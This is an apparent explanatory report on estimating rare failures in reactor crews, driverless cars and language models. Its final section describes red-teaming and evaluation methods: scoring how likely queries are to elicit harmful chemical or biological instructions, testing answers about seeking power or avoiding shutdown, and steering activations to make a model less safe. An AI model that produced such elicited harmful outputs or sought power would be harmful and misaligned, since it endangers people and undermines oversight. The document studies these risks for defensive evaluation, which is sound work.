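The teams' predictions for the same task differed widely. After the assessors dropped the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest still spanned a factor of about 30 to 100 in the tube-rupture accidents and about 10 in the water-supply accidents. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator could not safely treat any method's as upper limits.

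Predictions for the water-supply accidents may have agreed better because the teams made them after seeing how their tube-rupture predictions had turned out. One team used ATHEANA, a method that relies on detailed accounts of how a crew might go wrong. Its tube-rupture predictions were mostly inaccurate, but it then adjusted its expectations of the Halden crews, and its water-supply predictions were very close. That is encouraging for the method, but analysts of a real plant can rarely correct their predictions by comparing them with how its crews perform. The water-supply accidents also involved only one main task, and many teams used the same model for part of it, which would have made their answers more similar whether or not the model was right.

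Many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest tasks, including the false valve indicator, the tube rupture without radiation readings and the stuck level gauges, often because they gave too little weight to diagnosis. Some methods let the analyst leave out diagnosis once the crew has opened the right procedure. But crews keep interpreting the plant's condition while they work through a procedure, and in the hard tube rupture the procedure did not lead them to the leak. Most of the crews that found it did so by noticing the water level rising in one steam generator.

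Many teams were too pessimistic about the seven crews that had missed the first deadline for direct cooling, all of which recovered. Analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again, for the same reason that they include common-cause failures of pumps. But after the missed deadline, the steam generators were empty and the crews had more signs that something was wrong, so the first failure had made the right response easier to recognize. None of the teams had allowed for that possibility.

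### Ranking tasks and naming causes

The failure counts were strong evidence about the hard tasks but very weak evidence about the easy ones. The assessors used Bayesian statistics to turn each count into a range with a 90% chance of containing the true probability. With a standard uninformative prior, seven failures in seven runs give a range from 77% to almost 100%, while no failures in 14 runs give one from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 8. Almost any sensible prediction for an easy task would fall within that second range.

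The lower end of that range comes mostly from the prior. Bye writes that the researchers could not tell from 14 successes out of 14 whether the failure probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

The assessors therefore relied on two other comparisons. One was whether a team had ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. According to *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, the Halden staff and the assessors agreed on a ranking before anyone compared the predictions with the crews' performance. They counted near misses and visible struggles as well as failures, which let them separate tasks with the same number of failures. For example, no crew failed to cool the reactor in the hard tube rupture or to stop the emergency injection in the easy one, but the crews found the cooling task much harder.

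Many teams' probabilities did not follow this ranking. Some teams gave similar probabilities to tasks that no crew failed and to tasks that most crews failed. Even a correct ranking would not have shown whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

The assessors also compared the causes that a team had named with the difficulties that crews actually had, and they gave this comparison more weight than the numbers. If a team predicted that a crew would miss the leak because a step in the procedure depended on a radiation reading, the assessors could check the recordings to see whether that happened. Each run could show where a crew hesitated or misunderstood something, even if the crew eventually succeeded.

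Bye reports that teams which overlooked the difficult steps got the probabilities wrong, whatever method they used. Forester and colleagues describe analysts who gave a good account of what would go wrong but assigned it a probability that was far too low. Some teams produced reasonable probabilities for easy tasks without finding all the influences on the crew, perhaps by luck. Naming the right causes helps in deciding what to fix, but it does not show that the analyst can use them to estimate a probability accurately.

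Even the observed causes were partly a matter of opinion. The researchers had expected to identify them easily from the recordings, but several factors usually acted together. A crew might have coped with a poor procedure if it had trained for that situation, so its error could be attributed to either the procedure or the training. The experiment varied only the complexity of the accidents, so it could not separate the effects of the other factors.

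### Two teams with the same method

At Halden, with one exception, a single team used each method, so nobody could tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or from the people using it. To address this, a follow-up at an American plant (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*) had nine teams predict how four crews would perform on the plant's training simulator. Four methods were each used by two teams, and the ninth team used a mixture. This time the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors.

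| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the reactor's main pumps after they lose cooling, during a flood of unrelated alarms | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator after a loss of water supply that hides the leak | 3 of 4 |
| Start direct cooling when a gauge falsely shows that water is flowing | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator, with no complications | 0 of 3 |

Most teams again underestimated the hardest task. Otherwise the predictions were somewhat better than at Halden, and most teams ranked the tasks correctly or nearly so. Some of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study, and they may also have found American crews easier to predict.

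Teams using the same method usually agreed within a factor of ten. Liao and colleagues trace many of the remaining differences to choices the methods left open, such as how finely to divide a task and whether to assume a crew would notice and correct its own mistakes. Results from SPAR-H varied more than those from the other three methods.

All nine teams correctly named the uncomplicated leak as the easiest task. Yet their probabilities for it differed by a factor of about 1,000, more than for any other task, with two predictions far from the rest. Liao and colleagues suggest that the profession has no agreed error rate for a trained crew in good conditions. This gap is serious because good conditions are much more typical of the tasks in an ordinary PRA than the hard scenarios are.

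The simulator runs could not settle the disagreement, because three successes out of three are compatible with any failure probability up to about 44%, by the same Bayesian calculation. The teams agreed best on a fifth task, for which eight of the nine predictions were well within a factor of ten of each other. Nobody could check these predictions, because a crew would have faced the task only if it had failed to shut the reactor down by hand before the automatic system did, and all the crews acted in time.

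### What harder scenarios can test

The organisers made some accidents difficult on purpose, because otherwise they would have seen hardly any failures. If crews fail a task once in 1,000 attempts, 14 crews will produce an average of 0.014 failures, but if complications raise the failure probability to one half, they will produce an average of seven.

But those seven failures measure only the probability of failing when the complications occur. To get the overall probability, an analyst also needs to know how often the complications occur and how often crews fail without them. Suppose one tube rupture in 1,000 comes with the complications of the hard version, and half the crews then fail. These cases add 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one failure per 2,000 tube ruptures. If crews fail in 1 in 100,000 ordinary ruptures, the complicated cases cause 98% of all failures, and the hard test has covered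 the main source of failure. If crews fail in 1 in 100 ordinary ruptures, the complicated cases cause only 5%. Fourteen successes in the ordinary version would be too few to tell which failure rate is right.

Analysts also can't use failure rates in hard conditions to estimate those in normal ones, as engineers can after overloading a bridge. With a single false indicator, failures involving the relief valve went from none to seven out of seven. The causes of failure also change. Crews in the hard accidents mostly failed because they misunderstood the plant, while a rare failure in an easy accident might come from skipping a line in the procedure. A method could predict one kind of mistake well and the other badly.

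The hard accidents were plausible but rare, with far more going wrong than in a standard PRA scenario. A method that underestimates errors in them therefore does not necessarily underestimate ordinary errors. Such underestimates still matter for PRA, because an analyst who misses how badly a false reading can mislead a crew may leave out the situations in which a serious accident is most likely.

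### Records from routine training

Operators train in simulators throughout their careers, so their training can provide many more observations of ordinary tasks. The NRC's SACADA programme began collecting them in 2012. Instructors at the plants record whether a crew did what each step of an exercise required and what conditions the crew faced. In a similar Korean programme, HuREX, specialists extract the data from videos and simulator logs.

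According to NRC slides from around 2019, SACADA had about 25,000 data points. These include failures, and they cover five kinds of mental work, from noticing alarms to choosing a response, under many different conditions. Even 25,000 successes at one kind of task would only show that the error rate for that task was below about 1 in 8,000. Participation is voluntary, and the NRC acknowledges that fewer plants mean less data.

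Bye points out two limits to what more data can do. Routine training rarely includes the unusual combinations of faults that caused most of the failures at Halden. Analysts also have to decide which tasks are alike before they can pool records of easy tasks, which is the reference-class problem again. Bye concludes that analysts will still need a method for turning the data into a probability for a particular accident.

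The records can also show distinctions that the older methods missed. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes an exercise in which one of 14 crews did not notice that a cooling pump had stopped. An alarm had come on, but no procedure required the crew to look for it. Most failures to detect a signal in SACADA were also cases where the crew had to notice something unprompted. PRAs usually deal with signals that a procedure requires the crew to check, so a single error rate for "noticing a signal" could be misleading.

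The NRC has used SACADA and HuREX data in a new method, IDHEAS-ECA. In January 2025 it released *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, a report on the supporting database. The method calculates the chance that a crew runs out of time separately from the chance that it makes a mistake in its thinking or actions. Some of its numbers still come from expert judgement and from work outside the nuclear industry. Chang reports that early comparisons between simulator records and other sources, such as maintenance records, showed differences too large to ignore, and that nobody had yet explained them.

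More data have not removed the analyst's discretion either. When NRC staff tried the new method on existing PRAs, they could not confidently choose levels for some factors, which can have up to ten, so the agency started work on a more detailed guide. The NRC also paid another laboratory to review the technical basis for how the method combines different factors, a step SPAR-H handles by multiplication.

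A fair test of whether IDHEAS-ECA predicts crews better than the older methods would need another blind comparison, with new simulator runs whose results the method's developers had not seen. The 2006 Halden runs and the American follow-up would no longer be a fully independent test, because NRC staff have already used response times from both to study how much crews vary in speed.

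## Driverless cars: from predicted to observed deaths and injuries

Driverless cars now cover enough miles that researchers can count many of their failures on public roads instead of simulating them. They still don't cover enough miles to do this for deaths, the failures people most want to predict.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the chance p of a death in any one mile was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3/p miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

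A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car 20% safer than a human driver has a 91% chance of failing, and even a car ten times safer has a one in four chance.

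Measuring a modest improvement takes much longer, because testers have to count deaths in order to show that there are fewer of them. If H is the human death rate and λ the car's lower rate, the mileage at which the difference should just become statistically significant is

n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

For a car 20% safer than a human driver, this gives 5 billion miles. A test of that length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement, and raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. The human benchmark also changes over time, with the death rate falling from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods.

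### Re-running crashes in simulation

One method is to simulate what the automated driver would have done in past fatal crashes. John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's driverless car project, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the area around Chandler, Arizona. They then ran simulations with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. The software replaced the driver who had started the crash in 52 simulations and the one who had to respond in 39. According to Waymo, it avoided every crash in the first role and 82% in the second. In the three simulations where it made no difference, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

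Avoiding 52 crashes out of 52 gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the software's chance of failing to avoid a crash of that kind. This bound applies only to situations in which people had already crashed. The method can show which deaths the software might prevent, but it cannot identify deaths the software might add, because a list of human crashes includes none that only a computer would cause.

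Waymo also simulated crashes that its test drivers may have prevented, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes. Whenever a test driver took over, engineers gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor data from just before that moment and simulated what it would have done next. If the simulated car overlapped the recorded path of another road user, they also simulated how that person would have reacted. Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, the company counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Eight set off an airbag or would have done so.

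*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company used such simulated deployments to estimate collision rates and compare them with those of human drivers. Waymo considered neither simulation nor road driving sufficient by itself.

### Making dangerous situations common

Simulating ordinary traffic is cheaper than driving in it, but most of the simulated miles are just as uneventful. Importance sampling avoids this by generating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. If situation x has probability f(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulation, each crash in that situation counts with the weight

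w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of simulated drives.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 100,000, the automated car crashes in one such case out of 20, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is one in 2 million drives. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million drives to produce 25 crashes. If the tester puts a dangerous cut-in into half of all drives instead, 1,000 drives produce about 25 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and the estimate is

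25 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.0000005

This is the correct answer, from 50,000 times fewer drives.

The tester has to know which situations are dangerous, though. Suppose the car also crashes on one drive in 100,000 because low sun blinds a camera, and the tester almost never simulates low sun. The run of 1,000 drives will very probably still give an estimate of one crash in 2 million drives. The true rate would be 21 times higher, but the tester would see nothing wrong in the results. The weights also depend on real traffic data, so if dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the tester believes, the estimate is ten times too low.

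In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around an automated car to find dangerous manoeuvres themselves. The vehicles learn almost nothing from uneventful driving, so the researchers cut it from the training data and joined up the critical moments. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. This comparison shows that the sampling works, but only data from real roads can show whether the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

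### Adding road miles to earlier confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues instead analyzed road tests using conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier for reactor software.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least ten times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% confident that it is no worse than one. The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car exactly ten times safer and the other 10% on a car barely worse than a human. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the safer car are

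9 × e^(0.9 × p × n)

These odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes 76 million miles. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 300 million miles, and one who starts with 10% needs 524 million, nearly twice Kalra and Paddock's figure.

If someone dies during the test, the least favourable prior assigns the assessor's confidence to the possibility that the car is nearly perfect, because a death would be very unlikely with such a car and so counts heavily against it. The assessor therefore also has to state an upper limit on how safe the car could be.

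*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list by a co-author of one of the papers on this approach, calls the approach more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's because nobody would build such a car without good reasons to expect it to be safe. But the post also says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the test depends heavily on confidence before it.

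### 271 million miles

The mileage grew much faster than Kalra and Paddock's 100-car fleet would have allowed. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo published the results that September.

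| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's rounded figures. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, so they are somewhat too narrow.)

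These figures include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the company's peer-reviewed papers, which use the same methods. At 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. At 56.7 million miles, they found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The estimated reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed between the 7.1-million-mile study and the current figures, although the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

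Researchers outside the company get a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe it in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that one would have in only 22% of cases. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate (confidence interval 60 to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81% (68 to 89%).

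These findings may not hold for other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the others publish little or nothing about their mileage.

### From injuries to deaths

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. With two deaths, Kalra and Paddock's test would require about 580 million miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would take another year and a half to reach that distance, if nobody else died.

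Their benchmark is also a little unfair to a fleet, because it counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in a crash after 100. A fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars was in, so the human rate should also be per vehicle. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If the true number is two, the chance of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6%. That suggests an improvement but narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

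The injury figures are indirect evidence that Waymo's cars also reduce deaths. The reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general, and the cars avoid drunk driving, speeding and phone use, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. For human drivers in these cities, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. If the same proportion applied to Waymo's three such crashes, the expected number of fatal crashes would be 0.3 instead of six.

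But the same ratio may not hold for a different kind of driver. Under Waymo's definitions, the two crashes with known deaths should both be among its three serious crashes. If only one serious crash in ten were fatal, the chance of at least two fatal crashes in three would be about 3%. Three crashes are far too few to establish a new ratio, but they suggest that once an automated driver has removed most of its own mistakes, the remaining crashes may be those caused by other people's worst mistakes, which are unusually deadly.

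Automated cars can also injure people in ways that statistics on human drivers don't predict. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. And because every car in a fleet runs the same software, one fault could kill several people before anyone stopped the fleet. Like the meltdowns of the three reactors at Fukushima, those deaths would not be independent, so a long record without deaths would be weaker evidence about their risk than the usual formulas imply.

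Finally, the published comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has not yet driven enough on freeways to include them, and crashes there happen at higher speeds.

### Which human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted people. This shows how replacing average drivers would change the number of crashes, but not whether the cars are as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Such drivers would have to be 5.6 times safer than average to match Waymo's record on injuries.

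The choice of streets has a large effect on the human crash rate. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and instead leave out robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in the injury crash rate, and Teoh and colleagues calculate 76%. Both reductions are large, but an error as big as the difference between them could make a car that was only slightly safer than human drivers look more dangerous.

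Fewer studies use other comparison groups. The pricing paper reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares automated cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who do the same job on the same streets. It found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers, and that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's.

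Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because some of its cars are empty. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, about half of the driverless Waymos had nobody inside. This can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large.

### The forecasts against the record

No published study appears to have compared the crash rates Waymo forecast in simulation with the rates its driverless cars later had on the road. Waymo describes its road record as a check on its safety process, but a record far better than the human average would look like a success even if the forecasts had been wrong by a factor of three.

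A rough comparison is possible for Phoenix. The eight real or simulated airbag crashes in 6.1 million miles give a rate of 1.3 per million miles, about the same as Waymo's current figure for human drivers there. Waymo's driverless cars have since had 0.30 per million miles. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because 0.30 is below the range of rates compatible with eight crashes, 0.57 to 2.6. The software may have improved after 2020, or the simulation may have been too pessimistic about how other drivers would react. Without a forecast for the later software, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

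Scanlon and colleagues' simulations can be compared with Waymo's record on the road only by type of crash. They suggested that the software would rarely start a crash but could not always avoid one that another driver started, especially from behind. On the road, Waymo's cars have had 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers and 96% fewer at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes zero. The pattern fits the simulations, but this is a weak test because any driver can do more to avoid hitting the car in front than to avoid being hit from behind.

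### New software during the count

Waymo's 271 million miles combine all versions of its software and hardware. Waymo explains that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each part. Strictly speaking, every update creates a new system to test, so the count should restart after each one.

Frequent updates make it nearly impossible to test a single version on deaths, but they still allow a reasonable test on serious injuries. At the pace of early 2026, a version that stayed in service for two months would drive about 33 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the rule of three would only put its death rate below about eight times the national human rate. Human drivers would have about seven crashes with serious injuries over the same distance, so a version with none would be very unlikely to have as high a rate of these crashes as they do.

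Counting the old version's miles towards the new version requires confidence that the update did not make the car less safe. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version met some limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as safe. In the worst case, the assessor can be only 89% sure that the new version meets the limit, and more miles driven by the old version could raise that figure to at most 90%.

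That confidence has to come mostly from simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 scenarios in which Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver. One new release had more simulated collisions than the previous version because it braked earlier. Against the human model, the difference was a single collision. The release still met Waymo's criteria, and Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious, so it made no further changes. Waymo may well have been right, but the difference was too small to check against the road record.

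### Failures that the crash count misses

Recalls and investigations have revealed problems that nobody would have predicted from human crash records or injury counts. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because their software could let them drive into chains, gates and similar barriers that a person would easily see. The collisions were minor, and nobody was hurt.

Among the 45 most serious crashes that the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed in 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of how the car drove. A simulation of the driving software would not predict this kind of crash, because it assumes that the car stays intact.

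In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at the same time. This common-cause failure of the fleet hardly affects statistics on crashes per mile. The same is true of an incident in March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

The most troubling pattern involved children. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning signs out. The school district in Austin recorded several of these violations after Waymo first updated the software to prevent them, and in December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars to correct it. Reconstructions of fatal crashes between cars would not have tested for this problem, and the violations caused no injuries, so they don't appear in the injury figures. In 2026 the National Transportation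 Safety Board also began investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child had minor injuries, so the crash counts the same as any other minor-injury crash in the company's statistics.

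## Language models: estimating outputs too rare to sample

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Waymo's cars took years to drive 271 million miles, while a popular language model answers more than 271 million queries in a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test such a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, although it may then answer billions every day.

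Suppose a model answers 3,000 test queries without giving a dangerous answer. By the rule of three, its rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that could still mean up to a million dangerous answers daily. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, the test would almost certainly find nothing, yet the model would give about 100 dangerous answers a day. To show directly that it would give fewer than one a day, testers would need to check three billion answers and find every one safe.

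Testers of language models have one advantage over testers of cars and reactors. A model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities it has just calculated, and its developer can read those probabilities. Testers can therefore see how close the model came to a bad answer even when it gave a good one, much as analysts of reactor precursors estimate how close a plant came to a core melt.

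### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, start with a query's elicitation probability, their term for the chance that the model's answer to that query will show the behaviour in question. If a query gets a model to reveal a dangerous recipe once in 10,000 tries, its elicitation probability is 0.0001, and a tester who tries it once will almost certainly get a safe answer.

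The testers measure this probability for each query in a sample and keep the ten highest values, because a few unusually effective queries cause much of the danger in a large deployment. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the worst query's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten points and extend it.

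In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a hundred works once in a million tries, and the worst in a thousand works once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues at that pace:

| Number of queries | −ln p | Chance that the worst query works | Source |
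|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. The other is the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment, which can be high even if no single query reliably produces one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

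### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Anthropic's model Claude, trained to comply with any request, write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the tests, the behaviour was producing one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might give a model serving as its health assistant, and measured how likely the model was to pick the worse answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

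They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad answer. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They give their average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

| Forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, bell curve |
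|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: probability for the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Harmful keyword: share of queries above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one in the deployment | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Multiple choice: share of instructions that lead to the worse answer | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The line did far better than the bell curve, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 50. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The errors were small in absolute terms, so the largest misses were mostly for very low probabilities. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were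 within a factor of ten.

The line underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. Overestimating the danger is usually the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for a dangerous answer, since the model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query was only about 1.5-fold. This is encouraging, but a few hundred answers cannot reveal very small probabilities, so the experiment had less room for errors of many powers of ten.

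### What a larger sample cannot check

These forecasts could be checked because the "deployments" were just larger samples, at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and Jones and colleagues say they could have been test sets themselves. The check was a full validation, since the forecasts did not use the queries that tested them. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues consider this only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They also found, when they used the forecasts to plan searches for harmful answers, that the estimates tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

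A line through ten queries also can't account for a kind of query missing from the sample. Suppose one query in 10 million contains an odd phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a query, and even a check on 90,000 has less than a 1% chance. Both would probably look fine, but a deployment of a billion queries would produce about 100 failures.

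The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones. But users who find a query that works can repeat it and pass it on, so the worst queries become more common than they were in the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test the method against this behavior or on long tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row.

### Small models with known answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had already made a first attempt at a controlled test, using models small enough for the researchers to find the true probabilities by brute force. These models had one, two or four layers, whereas commercial ones have dozens. Each model always chose the most probable next token, so only the input was random. It was a string of random tokens from, for example, Spanish text or computer code. The task was to estimate how often such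 an input would make the model output a particular token.

They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and picked output tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The measured frequencies, which served as the true answers, were a little uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a frequency of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 4 billion to 1 in 400 million.

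Two of the methods used importance sampling, which generates the dangerous cases more often and corrects for it, as in the driverless-car simulations. They searched for inputs that pushed the model towards the target token. The other methods extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally to choose a token. The better one recorded the activations for ordinary inputs, split each set into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the target token even if no real run did.

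The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton chose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, so the method still relies on assuming independence, much as an engineer does when multiplying the failure rates of two pumps.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination. A bell curve fitted to the model's output scores was barely better than guessing the same number every time. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needed the estimates would not have.

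In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with a scoring formula that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced them. Recombination avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

A third method divides one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes random variations on them, and repeats. If a tenth of the set passes each round and the target appears after nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. These estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombination, but they varied more from token to token.

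The new method usually scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, and recombination scored better when underestimates counted much more. A regulator might reasonably prefer the second kind of scoring, but it can reward a method for overestimating.

### Rarer failures in larger models

Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, which a developer could easily block. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives any harmful answer to a particular query, using another AI model as the judge. They put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models. One, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each question 10,000 times, sampling tokens randomly, it gave at least one harmful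 answer to 74% of them.

To avoid generating 10,000 answers every time, the researchers altered the model's activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from this version, and corrected the estimate for the change. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

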